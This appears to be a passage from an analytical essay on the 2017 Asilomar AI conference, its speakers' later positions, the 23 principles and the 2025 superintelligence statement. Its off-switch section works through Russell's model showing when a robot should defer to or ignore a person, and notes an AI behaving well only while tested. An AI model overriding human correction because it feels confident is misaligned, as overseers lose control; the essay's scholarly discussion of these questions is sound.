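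By 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of Winograd schemas right. Some of that success came from word associations, the kind of surface clue Bengio had complained about, but later models also did well on harder versions designed to remove such clues. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises the list of "canaries" that Etzioni came to see as signs of approaching human-level AI. The list includes limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, as well as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that formulate their own learning problems.

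Video turned out to be harder than text. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) reported in March 2024 that learning without labels "works great", but he thought that generating predictions worked only for text and other data made of separate symbols. A language model can give a probability to each word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. His claim about video now looks too strong, because programs have since generated convincing clips, although a clip can look right even if the program doesn't model the physics reliably.

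LeCun's own answer has been to stop predicting pixels. In a talk at a computer vision conference in September 2026, he rejected pixel prediction as a false problem, according to 雷峰网's Chinese report, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out the details that nobody could foresee. His diagnosis is the same as in 2017, but at that time his slides showed predicted frames and GANs were the great hope for a remedy.

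### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun left Meta, formerly Facebook, in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to spend on his approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company builds "world models", which learn how the world works so that a machine can use them to plan, much as he proposed at Asilomar. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he considers large language models a dead end.

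LeCun is still not worried about extinction. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, also reports that he called Amodei "deluded". He explained his reasons more clearly in an earlier interview with The Hub, just before a public debate on existential risk. He compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, and said people have trouble imagining how to do it because nobody has yet invented the design for human-level AI.

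Much of the disagreement depends on that last claim. If the crucial design is still to come, its inventors can build safety in from the beginning, but if language models or something close to them are enough, companies are already scaling up the design and there is little time left to make it safe. LeCun's own 2017 examples count against him, because language models can now solve the puzzles he used to show what machines lacked. He could reply that a puzzle in words was never a good test of whether a machine understands the physical world. The comparison with turbojets also relies on the fact that an engine can fail on a test stand without hurting anyone. If an AI system behaves well only while people are testing it, its makers can't discover its faults that way.

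Bengio moved the other way. He told FLI after the conference that he had not thought much about AI safety before, and that Russell had "pretty well thought out proposals" (Conn 2017, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*). In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, he said that human-level AI could arrive within two decades "and possibly within the next few years", and that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates (Bengio 2023). If he was right about LeCun, the two men's later disagreement is more about whether people will be able to control human-level AI than about whether it will arrive.

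In early 2026 Bengio was in Davos to discuss "Scientist AI", the project of his non-profit LawZero, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*. Scientist AI is meant to explain the world and estimate what is true, but to have no goals of its own. Bengio had considered something like it in his Asilomar slides, where he wrote that people could have an AI that understands the world without having significant influence in it. He set the idea aside on the next line because in practice people would want AI that acts. On another slide he wrote that a machine could discover some of the most useful concepts only "by acting in the world". That would be a difficulty for Scientist AI, because a system that only observes might have to learn those concepts from people's descriptions.

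Ng has shifted as well. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports that at Davos in January 2025, he and Bengio agreed that AI could surpass human intelligence but differed over how far and how soon.

### Learning what people want

The last panel on Saturday discussed what researchers could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. The panelists were Nate Soares of MIRI, Legg, Mallah, Krakovna, Stefano Ermon of Stanford, and Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs the company that delayed training its next model in November 2026. No account of the panel quotes them at length, so Russell's Friday talk and Krakovna's summary of the workshop are better sources on what researchers at the conference proposed.

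Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, assumed that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people. The danger is that such a system will be extremely good at achieving something people don't want, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Almost any goal also gives a machine a reason to protect itself because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

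Russell spent several slides on reasons people give for ignoring the subject. One was that worrying about it is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison Ng had made famous. Russell replied that it was more as if people were spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. To those who said superintelligence would never happen, he pointed out that Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933 and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example is a good warning against saying "never", but plenty of supposedly impossible things won't happen, and it doesn't help anyone tell which ones will.

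Russell proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, and that it should start out unsure what those values are. It would learn about them mainly by watching what people do, through inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a commuter regularly drives ten minutes further to avoid a £3 toll. A machine could infer that ten minutes of the commuter's time is worth less than £3 to them. That inference would be wrong if the commuter had never heard of the toll road, or disliked its tunnel. In the version Russell preferred, the person and the robot are partners in a game. Only the person knows the values, so the robot has reason to ask questions first and the person has reason to teach it.

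Slate Star Codex raised a deeper difficulty, which is that people may have no consistent set of values for the machine to find. A program that wrongly assumed they did could predict behaviour very well and still end up with a monstrous idea of morality. Russell knew his data would be bad, and described humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent" and weak-willed, among other things, under the heading "Reasons for working hard".

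### Why a machine might accept the off switch

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its own off switch. Russell proposed not giving the robot a fixed goal. His workshop slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), contain a small model in which the robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide.

In an example of the model with invented numbers, the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which it is and will stop the plan only if it is bad.

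| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person to decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is best because the person will block the plan exactly when it would do harm. The robot gains from leaving the switch alone only because it is unsure whether the plan is good. If it were certain that the plan was good, acting and waiting would both be worth +10.

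The result changes if people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is worth +4, which is still better than acting. At an error rate of 40%, waiting and acting are worth the same, and above that the robot should ignore the person. In general, with these payoffs, a robot that thinks its plan is more likely good than bad should wait as long as the person's chance of error is smaller than the chance that the plan is bad. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan will therefore defer only to somebody who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

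That is sensible if the robot is right to be so sure. But it may be confidently mistaken, for instance because nobody ever showed it that people care about some side effect, and then it has little reason to accept the correction it needs. Russell evidently saw this, since he listed safety margins for a robot that is "unaware of some dimensions" of human values among his current research topics.

He was still working on it years later, when he said in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that machines of this kind would let people switch them off and that early versions could help a player build things in the computer game Minecraft. But he admitted that nobody could yet recommend them as a replacement for ChatGPT. The problems he considered unsolved included how to keep machines from satisfying people's preferences by changing them, and what to do when many people want different things.

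### Shared problems, rival methods

Krakovna's *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* groups the grant-holders' research under a few shared questions and gives each person's answer in a line or two. The table shows the answers to two of the questions: how to give AI systems complicated human values, and how a system can modify itself and stay safe.

| Problem | Researcher | Proposed method |
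|---|---|---|
| Values | Stuart Russell | Show the machine what people do |
| Values | Owain Evans | Also correct for people's biases and inconsistency |
| Values | Paul Christiano | Reduce how much human feedback the machine needs |
| Values | Francesca Rossi | Specify ethical laws as constraints |
| Values | Vincent Conitzer | Find patterns in people's ethical decisions and build them in |
| Values | Adrian Weller | Try to make moral concepts more precise and consistent |
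| Self-modification | Ramana Kumar | Model the system's reasoning about itself in formal logic |
| Self-modification | Bas Steunebrink | Make small changes and test each one |

Some of these methods could work together. Evans was repairing a weakness in Russell's approach, and Christiano's method would make that approach more efficient. Others rest on opposite beliefs about what is possible. Rossi's constraints require somebody to write down the ethical laws correctly in advance, which Russell wanted to avoid. Kumar was looking for a guarantee, while Steunebrink accepted that there might not be one.

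The Saturday panel had similar differences. Amodei and Soares both wanted more safety research but would have spent the money on different work. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which dealt with faults that researchers could study in the machine-learning systems of the day, such as a cleaning robot breaking things as it crosses a room. Soares's institute, MIRI, was working on mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, on the grounds that nobody understood the basic questions well enough yet.

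There was wide agreement on the problems but much less on the methods. Selman had the same impression of the conference as a whole. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said there was "general agreement" on paying attention to value alignment, but "different approaches" to achieving it, and "not everybody agrees on that". The variety was healthy in such a young field, because nobody knew which methods would work. But when guests spoke of agreement about safety, they were mostly agreeing that somebody should do the research.

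On a slide about giving machines human values, LeCun wrote that "for once" he was agreeing with Russell. He wanted machines to learn an objective from their human trainers by inverse reinforcement learning, but he also wanted a second, "hardwired, immutable" part, which he called the machine's instinct. Russell, however, argued that fixed objectives are dangerous. A permanent safeguard could help if its designers got it exactly right, but nobody could change it if they got it wrong. In his later talk, Russell said he agreed with LeCun "on one thing", namely that large language models may be a detour on the way to AGI.

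### Jobs

Economics took up Friday afternoon. On the first panel, Ng, Suleyman, Daniela Rus of MIT, Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Peter Norvig of Google discussed how AI was changing work. On the second, the economist Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia, Andrew McAfee of MIT, Schmidt, and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn discussed the wider economy. Nobody who wrote about the conference seems to have quoted Ng or Suleyman from the first panel.

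According to Slate Star Codex, most of the economists seemed convinced that technological unemployment was "real, important, and happening already". In *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work*, Vardi (2017) compared the rising output of American factories with their employment, presented data on men's participation in the labour force, and used the heading "The Future is Now". McAfee described a 40-year "hollowing out" of mid-level jobs as machines took over routine work. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017), his remedies were education reform, less regulation and a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners in the United States.

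One of the economists used the history of horses to answer the old objection that new machines have always created more work than they destroyed. The stirrup made horses more useful, and even the railway increased their numbers, although it replaced them on long journeys. Then the car came and their numbers fell. Innovations can therefore help a worker for centuries before one replaces the worker altogether. The analogy shows that this can happen, but not that AI will do it to people, who can retrain and vote, as horses could not.

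Many of the economists recommended retraining. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex was surprised to find top economists enthusiastic about teaching unemployed truck drivers to code. He wanted to ask how they expected this to work when 30 to 50% of pupils fail high school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he found the figure.

Speakers hedged less about job losses, a near-term question, than the superintelligence panel did with its "probably", "maybe" and "perhaps". Part of the difference may come from the sources, since a blogger or a university news page summarising a talk is likely to drop the hedges. Judging from the slides, I think having data mattered more than having a short time frame. Bengio and LeCun were just as blunt about what machines could not do in 2017, which they could check, but were more careful about what might work next.

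The blunter statements were not always more accurate. The economists cited a draft paper by Daron Acemoglu which estimated that one more robot per thousand workers cuts wages by 1.2 to 1.6%. In the version Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2020, the estimate was 0.42%.

### Weapons and the law

Sunday's three panels covered policy, law and ethics. Altman was on the law panel with Kate Crawford of Microsoft, Scherer, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Kent Walker of Google. No published account of the discussion mentions Altman or Crawford by name.

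Roff-Perkins made the strongest impression. Bengio told Conn that her tone was quite different from that of the other presentations, which was good because "we do need a wake up call". He had not realised that armed forces were already playing with words to obscure how they used AI in weapons. Her own research, according to Krakovna's summary, sought to define "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons at three levels, from the single engagement up to overall strategy. Peter Asaro of the New School was asking who is responsible for what such a weapon does. Lin told Conn that the United Nations had agreed only the month before to hold formal meetings on whether to regulate autonomous weapons.

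Bengio also thought the speakers at the conference had not said enough about misuse. Most of them, including Russell, had talked about machines that fail to do what people mean, and fewer about people who use working machines to do harm.

For some guests, the use of AI in courts was a more immediate worry. Slate Star Codex gave the example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody knows, because the program that made the decision cannot explain it. Selman had a similar concern about machines that are less intelligent than they seem. He told Conn that a self-driving car "has no idea it's driving you anywhere", so a pedestrian may expect it to brake when it has not detected them.

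Selman also remembered one speaker at the meeting predicting that computers might soon be able to fake a video of a person talking. Within a year, people were posting such videos online. He remembered another speaker describing cameras that measure how far a person's pupils widen. Selman thought that in five to ten years an interviewer on a screen might be able to see "exactly what you're thinking", but nearly ten years later no camera can do that.

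## The 23 Asilomar AI Principles compared with what was said on camera

Between panels, the guests at Asilomar worked on the text that became the 23 principles. Panellists could say whatever they liked on stage, but a principle made the final list only if at least 90% of participants supported it. The recordings therefore capture individual views that may not appear in the principles, even where the same people addressed the same subject.

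### How FLI made the list

The list of principles began as a collection of opinions from existing reports on AI. By the end of 2016, the US government, Stanford University and the IEEE, the world's largest organisation of technical professionals, had all published long reports, as had dozens of others. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, says that Lucas Perry of FLI read every report the team had found and extracted the opinions. Tegmark started the book's epilogue on the flight home on 9 January, so his memory was fresh, but he was also an organiser and was delighted with the week.

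The team then grouped similar opinions and cut what Tegmark calls "redundant bureaucratic verbiage". It added some influential views that people had expressed only in talks or in conversation. A month before the conference, FLI sent the list to the participants, and their suggestions led to a much-revised version. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most, proposed new ones, and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all attendees on every version of every principle.

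Tegmark writes that the level of agreement in this last survey astonished the organisers and "allowed us to set a high bar". FLI apparently chose the 90% threshold after seeing the results. The support was still real, but there are 23 principles partly because of where FLI set the threshold.

The survey probably also came after the superintelligence panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's schedule, Saturday's small groups had until 3 p.m., when the superintelligence session began. FLI still had to compile their proposals before the survey. If the survey did come later, people voted on the long-term principles after hearing Musk, Hassabis and the others, so the vote is not an independent check on what the panel said.

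### What the 90% rule implies

Under the rule, at least 90% of voters supported each principle. If the same people rated every item, at least half of them supported all five long-term principles, even if a different 10% withheld support each time. Across ten or more principles, those who withheld support could include every voter, so the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone supported all 23.

The table also shows what would follow if every principle had reached 97%, a level that Tegmark reports for only some of them.

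| Support for each principle | Number of principles | Fewest who could support all | If objections were independent | Most who could support all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 90% | 23 | 0% | 9% | 90% |
| 97% | 5 | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| 97% | 23 | 31% | 50% | 97% |

The objections probably overlapped. Somebody who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would have disliked several of the long-term principles at once, which leaves more people who liked every principle. Tegmark also writes that most participants felt comfortable endorsing the whole list on a sign-up sheet that FLI passed around the auditorium. The number who liked every principle was therefore very likely far from the worst case, although people can sign a list while disliking one or two items, and their neighbours could see whether they signed.

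FLI's accounts omit the number of voters, the vote for each principle and the versions that lost. If 100 of the roughly 160 guests voted, 90% support would mean 90 people, or 56% of those who came. The rule also favours the wording with the fewest opponents. If 85% of voters loved a strong version and 93% could accept a mild one, only the mild one could enter the list. Without the losing versions, readers can't tell how often this happened.

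Tegmark reveals one principle that failed, "Consciousness caution", which was against making strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness or feelings. The drafters rewrote it many times and replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience" in the last version, but it got only 88%. If all 160 guests voted, that was about three votes short.

The failed principle was much more modest than Chalmers's suggestion on stage to build human-like AI to avoid a world without consciousness. The final list has nothing on machine consciousness apart from a research question in Principle 2 about the legal and ethical status of AI. Although 88% of the voters were willing to endorse a sentence on it, anyone who read only the principles could easily conclude that the participants had not cared about the subject.

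### Principle 19 and the nine panellists

Under Principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there is "no consensus". All nine panellists had just called superintelligence possible, so the principle seems more cautious than their answers.

The principle was right that the field had no consensus, though. The nine panellists agreed with one another, but a quarter of the senior researchers in Etzioni's survey had said that superintelligence would never come. A panellist who was certain that it would come could still sign, because he was only agreeing that nobody should plan on AI reaching a limit. The principle is weaker than the panellists' own claims, but people who disagreed about the facts could all follow it.

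Tegmark, Weld and Roman Yampolskiy interpreted the principle against strong assumptions about AI's upper limits differently. For Tegmark, anyone who says "Superintelligence is impossible!" violates it. Weld was bothered by the implication that superhuman AI was imminent, but he agreed with the principle simply because, as a scientist, he opposed any unjustified assumptions. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case, and told the Future of Life Institute that "we should assume that AI will become maximally capable". Taken literally, that is a very strong assumption about upper limits, which is what the principle warns against.

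Yampolskiy meant it as a rule for planning, not a forecast, and he argued that people would still be in great shape if it proved wrong. His argument ignores the time that preparation takes away from other problems. Weld wanted people to worry more about lost jobs and about paying for health care and education, and governments have less time for those when they work on superintelligence.

The principle is also about how capable AI could become, not when, so a researcher who expects superintelligence in 200 years can honestly sign it. Timing was where sceptics such as Ng differed most from people who thought the matter urgent.

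Tegmark, who moderated the panel, writes in his book that all nine panelists agreed superintelligence would "probably" be developed and that safety research was important. This is closer to Bostrom's answer in the opening round than to the plain yes that most of the others reportedly gave, and a little weaker than the press reports of the panel.

### The other principles beside the film

The table pairs six principles with the closest remarks from the superintelligence panel. The wording of the principles comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

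| Principle | Main point of the text | Nearest remark on stage | Text compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams "should actively cooperate" so that nobody cuts corners on safety | Hassabis: leading developers should agree on safety procedures, even if checking takes three years | Broader but weaker |
| 19, Capability Caution | No "strong assumptions" about upper limits | All nine: superintelligence is possible | Weaker |
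| 20, Importance | Advanced AI "could" profoundly change the history of life | Musk: either superintelligence or the end of civilisation is coming | Weaker |
| 21, Risks | Efforts "commensurate with their expected impact" | Harris: nobody knows how long the safety work will take | Stronger on the duty, vaguer on the amount |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" | Several panellists: takeoff will last days or years | Stronger |
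| 23, Common Good | Superintelligence for "all humanity rather than one state or organization" | Musk: anyone who wants AI should have it | Vaguer |

Principle 5 applies to every team that builds AI, whereas Hassabis was talking about the most capable developers. But the principle doesn't require anyone to wait, so two companies could share all their safety tests and still compete to build AI as fast as possible.

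Several people doubted that even this much cooperation would happen. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the AI professor Susan Craw expects the principle to be hard to police except through people accepting it. The philosopher Susan Schneider points to countries and companies with a stake in secrecy. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who was at Asilomar, thinks people would race at the expense of safety only because the benefits go mostly to themselves, so he calls cutting corners "an act of selfishness". He overlooks developers who race because they believe a rival would be more dangerous. They may be wrong, but they aren't selfish, and appealing to the public good won't stop them because they think they are already serving it.

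Principles 20 and 21 both use the word "commensurate". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the principles, told Conn that he agreed with Principle 21 in general but worried about this word. He said that if people multiply the size of a disaster by its probability, a huge disaster can dominate the calculation however unlikely it is. His example was a probability of 0.000001%.

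With 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that probability of extinction works out at 75 expected deaths, which would hardly distort anyone's priorities. The distortion comes from counting future generations. If extinction would also prevent 10 million billion future lives, the same probability amounts to 100 million expected lives lost. But few people who worried about AI thought the danger was that small. In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome, and 5% of everyone then alive is 375 million people. Lin's objection is a good one against counting the far future without limit, but Principle 21 requires a great deal of work even if only living people count.

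Principle 22 is the strictest of the six. The panellists disagreed about whether takeoff would last days or years, and the drafters avoided the argument by covering systems that "could" lead to rapid improvement. But the principle applies only to systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves, which leaves a gap. The coding agents behind what Hassabis called "soft self-improvement" in 2026 are designed to write software, so a company could claim that Principle 22 doesn't apply to them, even if they write most of their successors' code.

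Principles 21 and 22 are also the only two of the six that use the word "must", but neither provides for enforcement. On stage, a speaker who was almost certainly Musk had asked for a government agency. None of the 23 principles calls for one, or for an international body. The Trustless Computing Association concluded from the film that the panellists mostly agreed on an urgent need for international governance. If they did, either nobody proposed it as a principle or it failed to get 90% support. More likely, some panellists favoured it and the others didn't give their views on it.

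Under Principle 23, one company could build and control superintelligence if it did so for everyone's benefit. Musk wanted everyone to have the power itself. Bostrom's idea of a careful leader who promises to share the benefits fits the wording much better. Both men could support the principle, which is probably why it passed. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious principle and asked whose ethics developers should follow if people turn out not to share any.

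### Other doubts among the signers

The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 15 interviews with researchers about the principles. Selman is the only interviewee who was also one of the nine panellists, so the film is a better guide than these interviews to what the other eight thought.

Lin had the most objections. He thought that "beneficial" in Principle 1 and "as many people as possible" in Principle 14 implicitly commit people to consequentialism, the view that only results matter in ethics. Adding up benefits could justify torturing a few people to make many happier, which is why societies also have rights. This was a little unfair to the list, because Principle 11 requires AI to be compatible with human dignity, rights and freedoms. But the drafters didn't say which principle takes priority when they conflict.

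Lin signed anyway. FLI had combined many earlier proposals instead of adding one more, and he thought the result was heading in the right direction. But if principles were the main defence, he said, "then we're going to be in for a rough ride". The recent American election had made him more pessimistic than he would have been a year earlier.

Other signers wanted the text to go further. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought Principle 10, on aligning machines with human values, should also cover systems that only advise a person who makes the final decision. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales supported Principle 18, which says that people should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. But he considered the wording out of date because, he said, such a race was already happening, with "stupid AI" that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians.

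### Platitudes and common knowledge

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex called most of the draft principles "generic platitudes" and compared the geniuses debating them to people in a sensory deprivation tank, whose brains start to hallucinate because they have nothing to work on. Some guests rolled their eyes at the project and others became very emotional about it.

Tegmark admits that some of the principles sound about as controversial as praising motherhood, but argues that many have "real teeth". His test is whether anybody would defend the opposite of a principle. Principles 19 and 21 pass, because people do say that superintelligence is impossible or that research on existential risk is a waste. But hardly anyone would defend the opposite of Alexander's example of a platitude, that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. Each man is mostly right, but about different principles.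 The test is also rather easy to pass, because a principle can contradict an opinion without changing what any company does.

Alexander also thought the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, whether or not everyone did. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose 60% of researchers privately think the subject matters, but each believes that only 10% of colleagues would agree. Most will keep quiet, like the postdoc who hid his interest from a professor who was hiding the same interest. One public show of support can get them to speak up, even if it leaves them overestimating the share who agree at 95%.

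The vote gives some reason to think that the agreement among attendees was sincere. Principle 2, on funding research into AI's beneficial use, and Principle 10 each got at least 90% support. There was less agreement outside the conference. In the 2016 survey, 48% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to support Alexander's suspicion about the field as a whole.

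The attendees were also mostly American and European. This weakens Principle 5 more than the others, because it calls for cooperation between teams, including those that weren't there. Conn admitted in August 2017 that the Partnership on AI consisted mainly of Western organisations, while companies in China were trying to catch up. Volunteers translated the principles into Chinese, Russian and other languages, which let more people read and sign them, but by then nobody could change the wording.

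FLI defended such a broad text as a beginning. Tegmark hoped it would lead to more detailed discussions and then to sensible policies, and Walsh called it "just a start". Tegmark also thought it could not have passed in San Juan two years earlier, when "pitfalls" was the most frightening word in the open letter. Principle 21 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks", which was progress for people who wanted the field to take such risks seriously. A narrower text with a regulator and deadlines would probably have lost many of the researchers whose names made the list useful.

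### From the principles to a prohibition

The principles passed 1,500 signatures within a month of the conference and had 5,720 by April 2026, so signing slowed a great deal after the first month. About a third of the signers were AI or robotics researchers.

By then FLI had moved to a much stronger position. On 22 October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities backed it at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By April 2026 the statement had 106,385 signatures, almost 19 times as many as the principles.

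Principle 19 cites a lack of consensus as a reason not to assume that superintelligence is impossible, while the 2025 statement cites it as a reason not to build superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, and someone who took the first seriously in 2017 might well have arrived at the second. Principle 23 already set conditions on developing superintelligence, but a laboratory could decide for itself that it met them, whereas under the 2025 statement it would have to convince other scientists and the public.

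The statement is also vague, since it doesn't define how broad a "broad" consensus must be or who would measure it. Supporters describe it differently, as some did with Principle 19. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Tegmark says that "experts want to ban it".

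The release names only one of the nine panellists, Russell, as a signatory. Musk did not sign, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. The other seven may also have signed, since the release highlights only well-known names. Two speakers from the other panels signed: Bengio and Nate Soares of MIRI, although Soares would have written a different statement, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another guest in 2017, signed too.

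There was also more Chinese involvement. At a discussion arranged by the US senator Bernie Sanders, the Chinese expert Zeng Yi said that he, the Chinese professor Xue Lan and "Max" (presumably Tegmark) had raised the statement together, according to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology.

Most of the people who build the systems did not sign the statement. Gizmodo reports that it came with comments from Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk, none of whom had signed it. All four run companies or divisions that develop advanced AI. Musk and Amodei had signed the 23 principles, which allowed them to keep developing advanced AI.

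## How the recordings were reported and quoted

Nobody seems to have published a complete transcript of the superintelligence panel. Writers typed out the passages they needed or summarised what they had watched. They often left out the speakers' hedges, and sometimes the question a speaker had been asked.

### Three versions of Hassabis on coordination

At least three versions of Hassabis's remark about racing and cutting corners on safety are in print. The longest comes from the Trustless Computing Association, Rufo Guerreschi's organisation, which wants international oversight of AI. Two others come from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked on the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and spoke on a panel about prediction at the Asilomar workshop.

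Dafoe quoted Hassabis in a June 2017 talk in Boston at EA Global, a conference on how to do the most good. He later put the remark on a slide in *Governing the AI Revolution*. The slides are apparently from his talk at a NIPS workshop on computer security that December. The conference lists that talk as *International Security and the AI Revolution* (2017).

| Part of the remark | Trustless Computing Association | Dafoe's slide | Dafoe's talk |
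|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | "I think the coordination problem is one thing" | "The coordination problem is one thing" | Left out |
| Race | "this sort of harmful race to the finish" | "this harmful race to the finish" | "a harmful race to the finish" |
| Why safety gets cut | "it does not contribute to AI capability" | An ellipsis | Left out |
| Scale | "I think that's going to be a big issue" | "That's going to be a big issue" | "This is a big issue" |
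| Governments | "it seems that's going to be a hard problem" | "that's going to be a hard problem" | "it's extra hard" |
| Hedges in these pieces | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The passage that the slide replaces with an ellipsis has two more hedges in Guerreschi's version, "may" and "a bit".

Readers can confirm what Hassabis said only by watching the film, and Guerreschi's transcript is rough. It gives Erik Brynjolfsson's name as "Eric Rinolson" and shortens Musk's remarks a great deal. Musk's statement that people must work out what world they want is 22 words long in Big Think's version but only nine in Guerreschi's. The transcript is more accurate for Kurzweil, whose sentence about keeping the technology safe is identical in 33rd Square's report, except that Guerreschi has "I think" at the start.

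People who shorten speech usually drop phrases like "I think" and "sort of" and rarely add them, so Hassabis probably did say most of the hedges in the first version. In the transcript, he also trails off with "and things", which sounds like him. In 2025 he warned Axios about "nations competing and other things like that".

The slide drops "I think", which does little harm because Hassabis was answering a request for his opinion. It also adds "we should focus on now" in brackets, which helps the reader understand what the question was. The ellipsis correctly marks an omission, but the omitted words gave his reason for expecting developers to cut safety, which was the most informative part of the remark.

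The version in the talk changes the meaning more. Hassabis was predicting a big issue, but in the talk it already "is" one. Dafoe then added that "It's a race between countries", which goes further than Hassabis's quoted words. Whoever edited the talk's transcript for clarity may have made some of the changes. The slide is closer to Guerreschi's text, even though it came later.

Dafoe also told the Boston audience that Altman and Hassabis were asking questions like "What is the voting rule that we should use" for controlling superintelligence. "Like" suggests he was illustrating the kind of question they asked, but the published transcript puts the question in quotation marks, so a careless reader could easily attribute those exact words to Hassabis. In Guerreschi's extracts, the closest Hassabis comes to that question is asking who will set the AIs' goals.

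In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) warns of "catastrophic corner-cutting" in his own words rather than using the Hassabis passage. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The model is better support for the argument because readers can examine its assumptions, whereas the remark shows only that the head of a leading laboratory shared the worry. The agenda cites the Asilomar principles in a footnote, as a statement of "some broadly appealing principles".

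### How a takeoff time became a forecast

Tegmark asked the panellists how long superintelligence would take to arrive after human-level AI. Marketing AI Institute reports the question correctly, but other writers leave out the starting point. Sogeti Labs, the blog of a technology consultancy, lists the topic as "Timescale". 33rd Square reports that Tegmark asked "when this may happen", although its next sentence hints at the starting point by mentioning hard and soft takeoff. Guerreschi writes that all the panellists agreed superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away".

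The date of superintelligence is the date of human-level AI plus the length of takeoff, and Tegmark asked only about the length of takeoff. Suppose two panellists both expect takeoff to last five years, but one expects human-level AI in 2025 and the other in 2095. Both would answer "years", although they expect superintelligence 70 years apart. In the 2016 survey, the even-odds date for human-level AI was about 2061. A five-year takeoff from then would end in 2066, 49 years after the panel. Guerreschi instead counts the five years from the day of the panel.

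At least two of the nine panellists probably expected superintelligence to take longer than ten years. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey ten months earlier. In 2018 Hassabis told Metz of the New York Times that people should use the quiet time to prepare for when things get serious "in the decades to come". Guerreschi wrote "may", and both men could have accepted a small chance of superintelligence within ten years. But that is much weaker than the agreement he reports, and none of the accounts records Tegmark asking for it.

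Guerreschi builds on this mistake in his next sentence, which begins "They therefore mostly agreed" and goes on to the urgent need for international governance. Some panellists did want governance, and there are good reasons to want it even if superintelligence is 50 years away, but the panel's reasons did not include a shared forecast of ten years or less. Anyone who judges the panel's accuracy when the ten years end in January 2027 will be judging a forecast it did not make.

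Musk's answer changed in a similar way. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as beginning "I think if" and then describing what "could be", but Big Think reports that he said an AI "will reach" the level of the most inventive human one day and will then pass it in a matter of days. Big Think's version turns a condition and a possible consequence into two predictions. Musk probably did expect machines to reach that level, but he did not say so in that sentence.

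### "No longer a debate"

In November 2017 The Next Web used the opening round to introduce an article about Stephen Hawking. The article reported that the panel had unanimously called superintelligence possible, and concluded that there seemed to be "no longer a debate" about whether computers will become more intelligent than people, only about when.

This moves directly from what could happen to what will happen. The article then turns to likelihood and reports that every panellist said "yes" to that too. A reader would not learn from it that Marketing AI Institute words that question differently and reports that Bostrom answered "probably".

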